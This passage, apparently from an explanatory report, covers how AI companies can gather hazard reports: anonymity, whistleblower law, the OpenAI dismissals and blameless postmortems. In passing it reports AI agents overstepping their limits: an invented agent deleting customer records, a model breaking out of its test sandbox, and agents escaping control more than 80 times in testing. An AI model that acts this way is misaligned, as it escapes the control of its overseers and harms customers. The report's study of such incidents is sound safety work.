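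| What the recipient passes on | People who could have written it | Chance for each | What the company still has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The setup script copies the live database password into the sandbox." | 4 | 25% | Nothing |
| "The coding agent's sandbox can reach live customer data." | 12 | 8% | The route to the data |
| "One of our agents has more access to customer data than it needs." | 60 | Under 2% | The product and the route |

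The last version protects the author well, but a busy manager could easily ignore it. It also no longer counts as a hazard finding, because it leaves out which system has the hazard.

Equal odds are optimistic, because managers suspect some people more than others. Suppose the lead thinks one outspoken engineer is three times as likely to report as each of the others. In a group of four, the lead would put the chance that this engineer filed a given report at 3 out of 6, or 50 percent. In a group of 12, the chance falls to 3 out of 14, or 21 percent. An outspoken engineer therefore needs a larger group to be as well protected as a colleague who draws less suspicion.

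Details that are harmless on their own can also identify someone when combined. For example, twelve people may know that the sandbox can reach live data, and ten may have been working on the weekend when the agent deleted a record, but perhaps only two people are in both groups. A report that mentions both facts then narrows the possible reporters to those two. The recipient therefore has to count how many people could know all the facts in the report together.

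Batching, which means holding reports and passing several on together, hides when each report was made. If four engineers discuss the password on Monday and a report about customer data arrives on Tuesday, the lead will suspect those four however general the wording is. If the report arrives a month later with six others, Monday's meeting is a much weaker clue. But batching doesn't disguise a fact that only four people know, and it delays reports. If the agent damages one customer's records a week, a 30-day delay means damage to about four more customers' records.

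NASA holds railroad reports for at least 30 days for this reason, and processing can take up to 90. It can warn a railroad about an urgent hazard sooner, though this can still take up to five days. Railroads complained that removing details made some reports hard to analyse, so NASA began giving each railroad a key to certain details, mainly track locations, that it leaves out of the public version. An AI company can similarly give the exact file to the person who will fix the script and share only the general lesson with everyone else.

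Sometimes the recipient can avoid the trade-off by asking for a check that would find the hazard anyway. For example, the security team could search every setup script in the company for live passwords. The search would find this one, and the team could point to the exact line without having seen the report. The search takes staff time, and it will look suspicious if the company has never done one before, so regular searches would give better cover.

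If only one person could have known about the hazard, rewording the report won't hide who wrote it. The recipient should tell the author this before passing anything on and let them choose whether to go ahead, unless the hazard falls under one of the published exceptions.

Confidentiality can't help an engineer who reports their own mistake, because the code's history usually shows who wrote each line. Anyone who looks into the copied password will find the name. A promise not to punish honest mistakes can help, but it has to cover mistakes that the company discovers by other means. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that under airline-run programmes, an employer can still discipline someone if the report was not its only source of information about the mistake. At an AI company, the code's history would usually be a second source, so the same exception would remove most of the promise's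 protection.

### What voluntary reports miss

Hospitals provide the best evidence on how much a voluntary system misses, because researchers can compare staff reports with patients' medical records. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), made this comparison for Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. It estimates that incident reports captured only 14 percent of the harm. Staff reported just two of even the 18 most serious events, which caused permanent disability or death, according to HealthExec's *OIG*.

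Classen and colleagues (2011) found an even larger gap at three leading US hospitals. Reviewers who searched patients' records for signs of harm found 354 adverse events, while the hospitals' voluntary reports covered four.

For AI companies, the reasons harm events went unreported matter more than the totals. Administrators in the 2012 study said that staff didn't think 61 percent of all harm events needed reporting, and that another 25 percent were of a kind staff usually reported but hadn't this time. The first group makes up about seven in ten of the unreported events. Anonymity would not have helped with those, but a clearer list of what to report might have. Administrators did have a reason to prefer this explanation, since it reflects better on their hospitals than saying staff were afraid to report.

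HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, suggests that definitions are still a problem. It found that staff often did not consider the missed events to be harm, because their hospitals defined it narrowly. TechTarget puts the share missed at 49 percent, but overstates the improvement from 86 percent in the earlier study, because the later study also counts events as captured if hospitals picked them up through other monitoring systems. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture.

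AI developers may miss a larger share of problems than hospital staff do, because a patient's fall is easier to recognize than a model that has learned to pass a test in an unintended way. But an AI company can log nearly everything its agent does, so it has better records to check the reports against.

The number of reports depends on how many hazards exist, how many of them people notice and how many of those they report. Because so much goes unreported, it can't be read as a rate of harm. Suppose one team has 100 hazards and reports 10, while another has 20 and reports 16. The second team reports more, though it has a fifth as many hazards. A manager who rewards low counts would reward the team with more hazards and teach both teams to report less.

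Report counts change for reasons that have little to do with danger. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 percent, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Railroad reports fell by 64 percent over the same period. Dividing by the number of flights would help correct for changes in air traffic, but not for changes in people's willingness to report. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) records that monthly reports from its business aviation members fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. It offers several explanations, including seasonal effects, safer flying and lower participation, but the count can't show which is right.

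Reports are still useful for deciding where to look. ACSF (2026) concludes that its data can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but can't yet measure how much risk has changed. If an AI company receives nine reports about an agent's permissions and one about something else, it has good reason to examine the permissions, but it can't conclude that they are nine times as dangerous. Several people may also have reported the same event, and NASA states that it doesn't verify the reports in its public database (*ASRS Database Online*).

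### What AI companies promise their staff

Several AI companies have made written commitments about internal reporting. Microsoft's 2025 *Frontier Governance Framework* says employees can raise concerns through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they choose. Anthropic's 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to maintaining a way for staff to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* directs employees with concerns about breaches, or about how the company applies the framework, to its Raising Concerns Policy.

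A channel for reporting policy breaches can miss ordinary hazards. An engineer who finds a live password in a sandbox may not know whether it violates a policy about catastrophic risk, and it may well not violate one. If the form has a field for which rule somebody has broken, that engineer will probably close it. Companies need to tell staff explicitly that they can use the channel for a hazard that breaks no rule and is nobody's fault.

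NVIDIA's approach includes interviews with engineering teams. An interview can reach engineers who would never file a report, because answering a direct question takes less courage than starting a complaint. The interviewer can also ask follow-up questions immediately. But an interview isn't anonymous, because the interviewer knows who is speaking, and it can be confidential only if no manager is in the room.

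The published policies are less clear about whether anyone independent receives the reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 75 percent on having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25 percent each, and the other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the 12 also scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company may have such people without mentioning them in its framework, but an engineer deciding whether to trust the channel would want to know who they are.

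Most of the companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A hazard-reporting channel would fill part of that gap with little effort, because an engineer who sees an agent do something strange can report it without fitting it into a category.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which they warn may not match what companies do. A company with a good policy may still receive no reports, which could mean that it has no hazards or that nobody trusts the channel. To show that people use its channel, a company could publish how many reports it received, how many senders it could question, how long they waited for a reply and how many hazards it confirmed. NASA publishes its monthly intake and number of alerts in its newsletter,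 without naming anyone.

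## Protecting reporters and candid records from punishment

A company can publish all of these figures and still get few reports if its engineers expect to be punished for reporting. An engineer who reports a hazard may suffer for it, perhaps by losing their job, while most of the benefit of a successful report goes to other people. Reporting also looks riskier than it is, because in a confidential system hardly anyone hears about a report that led to a polite reply and a fix, but everyone hears about a dismissal.

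The written report may need protection as well as its author. A regulator or someone suing the company can demand to read it years later, and a company worried about this may prefer its engineers to write less.

### Dangers that break no law

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. By refusing, Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of equity already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute.

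That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection for employees who publish confidential information about risks after every other route has failed. Companies have good reason to resist that last request, because each employee would decide when the other routes had failed, and nobody can take back a published secret. Without that protection, though, a company that ignores every internal warning can also decide whether outsiders hear about them.

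The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were legal. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies, only separate statutes covering particular kinds of wrongdoing. Federal employees, however, are protected when they disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law.

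Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for new legislation, apply this to the Hugging Face incident. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model could break out of its test environment and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them, because testing a capable model in a weak sandbox is not obviously illegal. An engineer in that position would need legal advice before saying anything, and many would give up at that point.

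### What the law covers in December 2026

Protection now depends on where an engineer works, what their job is and how bad the danger is.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the AI safety law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company who can investigate |
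| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
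| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (still a bill) | AI companies' employees | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | The company or the government |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a contract to prevent one. The definition of a covered employee includes members of a safety team but probably excludes an infrastructure engineer who copied a password.

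A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too narrow, but they don't mention that SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the AI safety law. That law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an employee who sees the company skip a promised test can report this without having to predict a catastrophe.

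Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. An ordinary anonymous web form won't meet these requirements because it gives the company no way to send the monthly updates. The company needs something like the mailbox that a reporter opens with a case number.

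If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This second requirement helps employees because an employer accused of retaliation will usually give another reason for the punishment.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. But an employee who wants to warn of a danger before any incident must rely on an older law, section 740 of the state's labor law, which Sayidali and colleagues identify as an exception among state laws. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors who interview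 engineers could learn of hazards that nobody would have put in a report.

The EU's AI Act extended the existing Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employees can also go directly to the authorities. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting AI model providers anonymously and answering follow-up questions. Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect somebody who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time. An engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool, but European law probably wouldn't protect them from being fired.

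Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025, and it has not become law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions.

None of these laws would clearly protect someone who reported the password in the invented example. Losing 212 customer records does far less than a billion dollars in damage, and it doesn't obviously endanger public health or safety. The engineer might have a case if the password broke a data-protection law, but would have to know that first. For most everyday hazards, people have to rely on their company's promises, if they believe them.

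### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

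OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave, orally and not in writing, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni reports hearing a similar reason, that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much talk with outside safety organizations.

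In Wang's case, the stated reason was opening an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. According to the letter, Wang had been given access for recruiting work, and the IT department failed to remove it when Wang asked. Wang then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. If that is accurate and complete, OpenAI punished an employee for a promptly reported mistake, and employees will stop reporting if that happens often. But OpenAI may know things about the case that it hasn't published.

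More details came out later in October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the reports behind the letter. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The company suspected a leak of model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns.

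Any AI company would want to keep its model designs secret, and OpenAI had particular cause to worry because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Still, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written by three people who help AI whistleblowers, argues that the dismissals show why companies can't be left to regulate themselves. OpenAI had just promised to work with independent evaluators and then, according to the researchers, fired people for talking to such evaluators. The argument depends on the researchers' account, which nobody outside the company can yet check.

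People still working at OpenAI can't check it either. Even if the company had excellent reasons for these three dismissals, an engineer there has to consider that a frank conversation with an outside evaluator could end their career. People who don't know exactly what is forbidden tend to avoid anything close to it. A clear rule against sharing model designs would deter people from leaking them, but an unexplained dismissal may also deter an engineer from telling METR that a test environment is insecure.

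The evidence that this has happened is thin. Korbak and colleagues write that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak, but they are a party to the dispute and don't say how many coworkers feel this way. Before the dismissals, OpenAI's staff were unusually outspoken. On September 11, Korbak posted about being unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy to be allowed to say so, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Colleagues who remember that post may well connect it with the dismissals three weeks later, whether or not the two were related.

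OpenAI could look for the effect by comparing its hazard reports from before and after October 1. The total would be hard to interpret because, according to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models, which would leave engineers with fewer hazards to notice. The share of reporters who give their names would be more informative. If that share fell sharply while the number of anonymous reports held steady, fear would be the most likely explanation.

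OpenAI would also need to compare how detailed the reports are, because at the railroad site where workers distrusted management, they filed many reports but included little detail.

A company can reduce the damage without giving up the right to fire people. It can publish a short rule, with examples, on what staff may tell outside evaluators, and name someone who will answer questions about it the same day. It can give written reasons for a dismissal. Before it fires anyone who has filed a hazard report in the past year, it can have someone independent of that person's managers review the decision. SB 53 is of limited use in such cases because it doesn't protect disclosures to METR, Redwood Research or any other private evaluator.

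### When a frank report becomes evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can use a process called discovery to make the other hand over relevant documents before trial. Government agencies can demand documents without suing anyone. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

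California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident and others like it. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. An engineer's written warning is nearly ideal evidence for such a claim. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives months before the incident that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

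The complaint also cites OpenAI's own report to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A lawyer at another AI company might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. Martelaro and colleagues found organizations that had avoided looking for hazards for much the same reason.

But having no records is a poor defence. The attorney general also blames OpenAI for missing signs that its agents had escaped, and accuses it of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies, four advocacy groups similarly stress that OpenAI took days to discover the Hugging Face attack. These are allegations,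 but they show that not knowing about a hazard can embarrass a company in court as much as knowing about it.

Companies often try to protect a sensitive investigation by having lawyers commission it, because US law generally shields communications made to get legal advice. This doesn't always work. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers hire the security firm Mandiant to investigate, but a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report without a lawsuit.

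Trying to keep an investigation legally privileged can also make it less useful. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who handle data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing reports or recommendations, and restricted who could see the findings. An AI company that handled hazards this way might keep the description of the copied password from the engineers on its other three products.

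Any report that is useful to an engineer's colleagues will also be useful to an opposing lawyer, but the engineer can avoid making it sound worse than the facts. "This agent will ruin somebody one day and nobody here cares" would look terrible in court and gives the security team nothing to act on. The risk-register entry from the invented premortem shows that the company knew about the hazard and was working on it. The most damaging document would be the same entry a year later with no repeat test, which the company can prevent by running one. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it must not delete relevant records, and it should tell its engineers so.

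### Whether hazard reports should be privileged

US hospitals have stronger protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can collect staff reports and its own analysis of them in a separate system and send them to an outside patient safety organization. This material is then privileged, so courts can't admit it as evidence or order the hospital to produce it, with narrow exceptions. One exception lets a judge in a criminal case release material that contains evidence of a crime and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The law also forbids hospitals from punishing staff for reporting in good faith.

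The privilege doesn't cover a patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. An equivalent law for AI might protect premortem slips and hazard reports while leaving code, logs, test results and legally required incident reports available to courts. Engineers could then speculate in writing about what might go wrong without worrying about how a guess would sound to a jury. Companies would have less reason to put lawyers in charge of finding hazards.

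The main argument against such a law is that it would hide misconduct. If managers read a privileged report about the copied password and released the agent anyway, customers who lost their records could get the setup script and the logs, but perhaps not the report, the one document showing that managers had known. That knowledge can distinguish recklessness from an accident. If the two OpenAI employees' warnings had gone through a privileged system, the attorney general might never be able to use them.

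Companies would also be tempted to send everything embarrassing through that system. A Florida hospital claimed the privilege for incident records that patients had a right to see under the state's constitution, and the Florida Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2017. AI would produce similar disputes, and probably more of them, because AI companies have no equivalent of the medical record, which has settled rules about what it must contain. A company could run its ordinary safety tests inside the protected system and then refuse to release the results.

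The privilege's benefits are uncertain too. Hospitals had been able to use it for years before HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, yet they were still missing half of patient harm, often for reasons that legal protection can't change. They might have recorded even less without the privilege, but the follow-up had no comparison group to test this.

Protecting the people who report is easier to justify than protecting the company's records, because a legal privilege for records deliberately hides information from the public and a rule against firing an engineer for an honest hazard report does not. If legislators want to try a privilege for AI, they could limit it to voluntary analysis and withdraw it when a company misses its own deadline for fixing a confirmed hazard.

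## How to run a blameless postmortem

After an incident, several people usually each know part of what caused it, and each has a reason to leave out their own role. A blameless postmortem tries to collect what they know by promising not to punish anyone for what they describe. The promise reduces organizational pressure to withhold information, and careful questioning can also correct a mistaken account that people have come to believe.

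Software engineers adopted blameless postmortems from aviation and medicine. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its book on keeping large online services running, sets out a procedure. A chapter with the same title in Google's later workbook compares a bad postmortem with a good one. John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, has written more about the meeting itself, where people decide how much to say.

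### Deciding in advance what needs a review

Google tells teams to decide in advance which events will trigger a postmortem. Otherwise the people who caused an incident may help decide whether it was bad enough to review. Google's usual triggers include any loss of data, an outage above a set length, a release that an engineer had to step in and reverse, and a problem that monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for a postmortem. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* adds the useful test of whether the outcome surprised people.

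Surprising behavior is a good trigger for a postmortem on an AI system, because an agent can do something alarming without causing an outage. An AI company could also require a postmortem whenever an agent reaches data or a system that nobody meant it to reach, or when a customer or another company finds a problem before it does.

Reviews take time, so a company with as many incidents as OpenAI reported to California could write one page about most of them and hold a meeting only for those that are new in kind or keep recurring. If it kept no record at all, its staff could get into the habit of handling anomalies informally, as the Three Mile Island operators did.

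### Finding out what people knew

The review starts with a timeline. In *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a post republished on Kitchen Soap, Allspaw wants engineers to describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they had assumed, and how they understood the order of events. Logs can show the actions and times, but the rest has to come from the engineers. Allspaw's guiding principle is that an action made sense to the person who took it, because otherwise they wouldn't have taken it, so reviewers have to find out why it made sense.

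After an AI incident, it is easy to neglect the accounts of the people involved. A company may have a record of every command an agent issued and the reasoning it wrote down, but no comparable record of what the engineers watching it did and thought. The facilitator should therefore ask each person for a written account within a day or two, before they hear everyone else's version.

When Etsy (2016) published its guide for facilitators, Allspaw described a review of a nine-minute outage. An engineer he calls Phil apologized for not paying attention, and the group was ready to record "engineer error". The facilitator asked Phil to describe the moment before the change went live. Phil had waited for the automatic tests, and he put the results page on the big screen to show that none had failed. A colleague pointed out that the page showed eight failures. The font was small and italic, with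 slashed zeros, so the eight looked like a zero. Most people in the room, including the facilitator, had misread it too.

Phil's confession was sincere, but if the group had accepted it, the inquiry would have ended, as it might have after a denial. The next engineer would then have looked at the same page and made the same mistake.

In another Etsy review, the facilitator asked each engineer to draw how they thought the system worked. Together, the drawings gave a fuller picture than one engineer could have produced, and people said which parts they weren't sure about. An AI team could draw an agent's permissions in the same way, since the person who wrote the sandbox and the person who gave the agent its tools may have quite different ideas of what the agent can reach.

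Suppose the invented team had released its coding agent with the live database password still in the setup script, and one Saturday the agent deleted 340 of a customer's records. Part of the timeline might look like this:

| Date | What happened | What the person knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | The infrastructure engineer copied the live password into the setup script | The test database was out of date and was holding up everyone's work. The agent couldn't run database commands yet |
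| May 20 | Another engineer let the agent run database commands | The design document said the sandbox could reach only a copy of the database |
| June 9 | Customer support treated a complaint about missing records as the customer's own mistake | Customers often deleted records by accident, and support staff couldn't see the agent's log |
| June 13 | The on-call engineer left a database alert for three hours | The same alert went off during every weekend backup |

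A different choice on any of these dates might have prevented the loss or made it smaller. Google's template has a section for root causes, but Allspaw warns that naming a single root cause gives people the comforting feeling that they have understood the event. If the team called the password the root cause and removed only that, support staff still wouldn't be able to see the log, and engineers would still be ignoring the weekend alert.

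### Writing it down and following it up

A first draft might contain this sentence:

> The infrastructure engineer carelessly put the live password in the setup script, and nobody bothered to check.

A blameless version would be longer:

> On April 7, the infrastructure engineer copied the live password into the setup script because the test database was out of date. The agent couldn't run database commands then. When it gained that ability on May 20, nothing prompted anyone to check which database the sandbox could reach.

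The second version still includes who did what, but it replaces "carelessly", which is a verdict, with the reason and the missing check, which somebody can fix. Writers sometimes go too far and remove the person altogether. "The script contained a live password" avoids blame, but it also leaves out that someone made a decision, so readers won't ask why.

A manager can undo the promise of no blame with one remark. In an example from Google's workbook, a vice-president says that somebody must have known beforehand that this was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened to that person. An engineer suggests asking instead whether there were warning signs and why the team might have dismissed them. For a company that wants to hear about hazards, this is the most useful question in the review, because people can say what they noticed without first admitting that they kept quiet.

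The document then lists actions. Google wants each one to have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end result. Its example of a bad action is making humans "less error-prone", which nobody can do by a given date. The invented team could write, "By July 10, the support lead will find a deliberately deleted test record in the agent's log without an engineer's help." A deadline matters because, as Google warns, a company that rewards people for writing postmortems but not for finishing the actions will accumulate unfinished actions.

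A case from Google shows what completing a postmortem's actions can achieve. Its maintenance software was retiring one rack of servers, and engineers reran the process after part of it failed. By then the list of machines to retire was empty. The software took the empty list to mean there was no limit, and within minutes it erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Google spent several weeks adding checks. Three years later a similar failure did much less damage, which the company credits to those actions. This is a single case, though, and Google chose it to promote the method.

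Before Google circulates a postmortem, senior engineers check that the draft is complete, covers the causes in enough depth and gives the actions suitable priorities. Google then shares it as widely as it can, by default with the whole company. The workbook's good example was ready within a week, while the bad one went only to the team, four months after the incident, when people would have forgotten details. Wide sharing would have helped the invented company because three of its other products use the same script.

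Sharing postmortems can also change what people expect to happen when they admit a mistake. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes before the engineer reversed it. The audience, including the founders, applauded, and the engineer received two bonuses from colleagues. A public example like this helps offset stories about dismissals. But this engineer had fixed the mistake within minutes, and it would be harder to get people to applaud someone who had known about a flaw for months.

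### Just culture and the question of accountability

Engineers who cause harm still answer for it in a blameless review, because they have to explain themselves to their colleagues and help with the repair. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". Allspaw argues that punishing them makes the next accident more likely. Engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers know less about how the work really gets done, and the conditions that caused the accident stay in place.

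This reply works well for Phil. It works less well for someone who knew about a serious danger and ignored it, and most organizations that use the method don't promise to forgive that. They aim for what safety specialists call a just culture, which balances learning from mistakes against holding people responsible. A widely used version, which David Marx developed for hospitals, separates three kinds of behaviour:

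| Behaviour | With the password | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the person didn't mean to do it | The engineer pasted the live password by mistake because it looked like the test one | Support the engineer and make the passwords easy to tell apart |
| Risky habit: the person chose a shortcut whose danger had come to seem small or justified | The engineer used the live password to save time, as others on the team did | Explain the danger and fix whatever made the shortcut attractive |
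| Recklessness: the person knew of a serious, unjustified risk and took it anyway | The engineer used it after the security team had warned that customers could lose data | Discipline |

The engineer in the invented example had a risky habit, but the shortcut looks worse after a customer has lost 340 records than it did in April. One way to limit this hindsight bias is to describe the situation to several other engineers, without saying how it ended, and ask what they would have done. Phil's facilitator did something similar by asking who else had seen a zero. If most engineers would have copied the password, punishing one of them is unfair and won't change the others. Their agreement doesn't make the shortcut safe, since the whole team may have come to accept an unsafe practice as normal.

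Someone other than the manager whose launch the incident spoiled should decide which kind of behaviour it was. If a postmortem turns up signs of recklessness, the facilitator should stop that part of the discussion and pass the matter to a separate inquiry, which shouldn't use what the person said in the review. The company needs to explain this before the first postmortem, because people who learn about it halfway through an interview will think it's a trap.

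The objection is strongest for executives. Google's method assumes that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. That is reasonable for an engineer who misread a screen, but if an executive read a warning and released the system anyway, the reviewers should investigate whether the assumption is true. The postmortem can still leave out blame. It should state who had the authority to stop the release, what that person had been told and what they decided, and leave any penalty to the board or a court.

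### What the studies of debriefs measured

Google is confident that postmortems have reduced its outages, but it gives no figures. Better evidence comes from studies of debriefs, or after-action reviews, in which people discuss a task they have just done. The US Army has used them for decades. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined the results from 46 samples and found that people who held debriefs performed better than comparison groups. The average effect was d = 0.67, which means that the average person with a debrief did better than about 75 percent of those without one. Keiser and Arthur's 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies found a somewhat larger average effect of d = 0.79.

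These effects are large, and they appeared for individuals as well as teams. But the studies measured whether people did or learned their tasks better afterwards, not whether anyone revealed a hazard they had been hiding. A debrief after a training exercise is also less threatening than a postmortem after an agent has deleted a customer's data, because few people expect to lose their job over a simulation.

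The meta-analyses also don't isolate the effect of blamelessness, because they compare debriefs with no debriefs, or one kind of debrief with another. An AI company can reasonably expect its teams to learn from talking through an incident, but the evidence that a promise not to punish makes people more candid comes mostly from the experience of companies like Etsy, and from the railroad and aviation programmes, where fear of punishment clearly affected what people reported.

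### Why near misses need their own review

Teams are least likely to hold a postmortem when things turned out fine. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed why in experiments published in 2008. They asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft because time was short. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw caused a problem after launch, and the spacecraft survived only because of where the sun happened to be. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission.

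Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and much lower after the failure, even though the manager had made the same decisions each time. In another experiment, people who knew that a simulated Mars rover had come through bad weather unharmed were more willing to drive it into bad weather again.

An AI team could easily reason the same way. If an agent reaches live customer data during a test and doesn't change any of it, the engineers may conclude that the safeguards held, when in fact the agent had no reason to delete anything. Motivated reasoning is especially easy here because the outcome really was good.

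Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin suggest a remedy. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The team reviewing a near miss should therefore start with the harm that nearly occurred and ask what prevented it. If a safeguard worked as designed, the team can record that and move on. If it was luck, the team should treat the event as it would have treated the accident, with the same owners and deadlines.

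### Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025

AI companies have begun to publish postmortems, and the same standard applies to them. A good one explains what people decided and why it seemed right to them.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests had gone to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system sometimes chose lower-quality responses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that running Claude on three hardware platforms complicated the work. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that on September 12, after engineers had put fixes in place, the company promised a postmortem. It linked to the postmortem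 on September 17, soon enough that Google would consider it prompt.

The document explains fairly well why people missed the problem. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations hadn't picked up what users were noticing, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, staff didn't at first connect them with a routine change to how requests were shared among servers. The postmortem also explains that engineers removed an earlier workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying fault. Removing it exposed another bug. That explanation meets Allspaw's test, because a reader can see why a competent engineer would have done the same.

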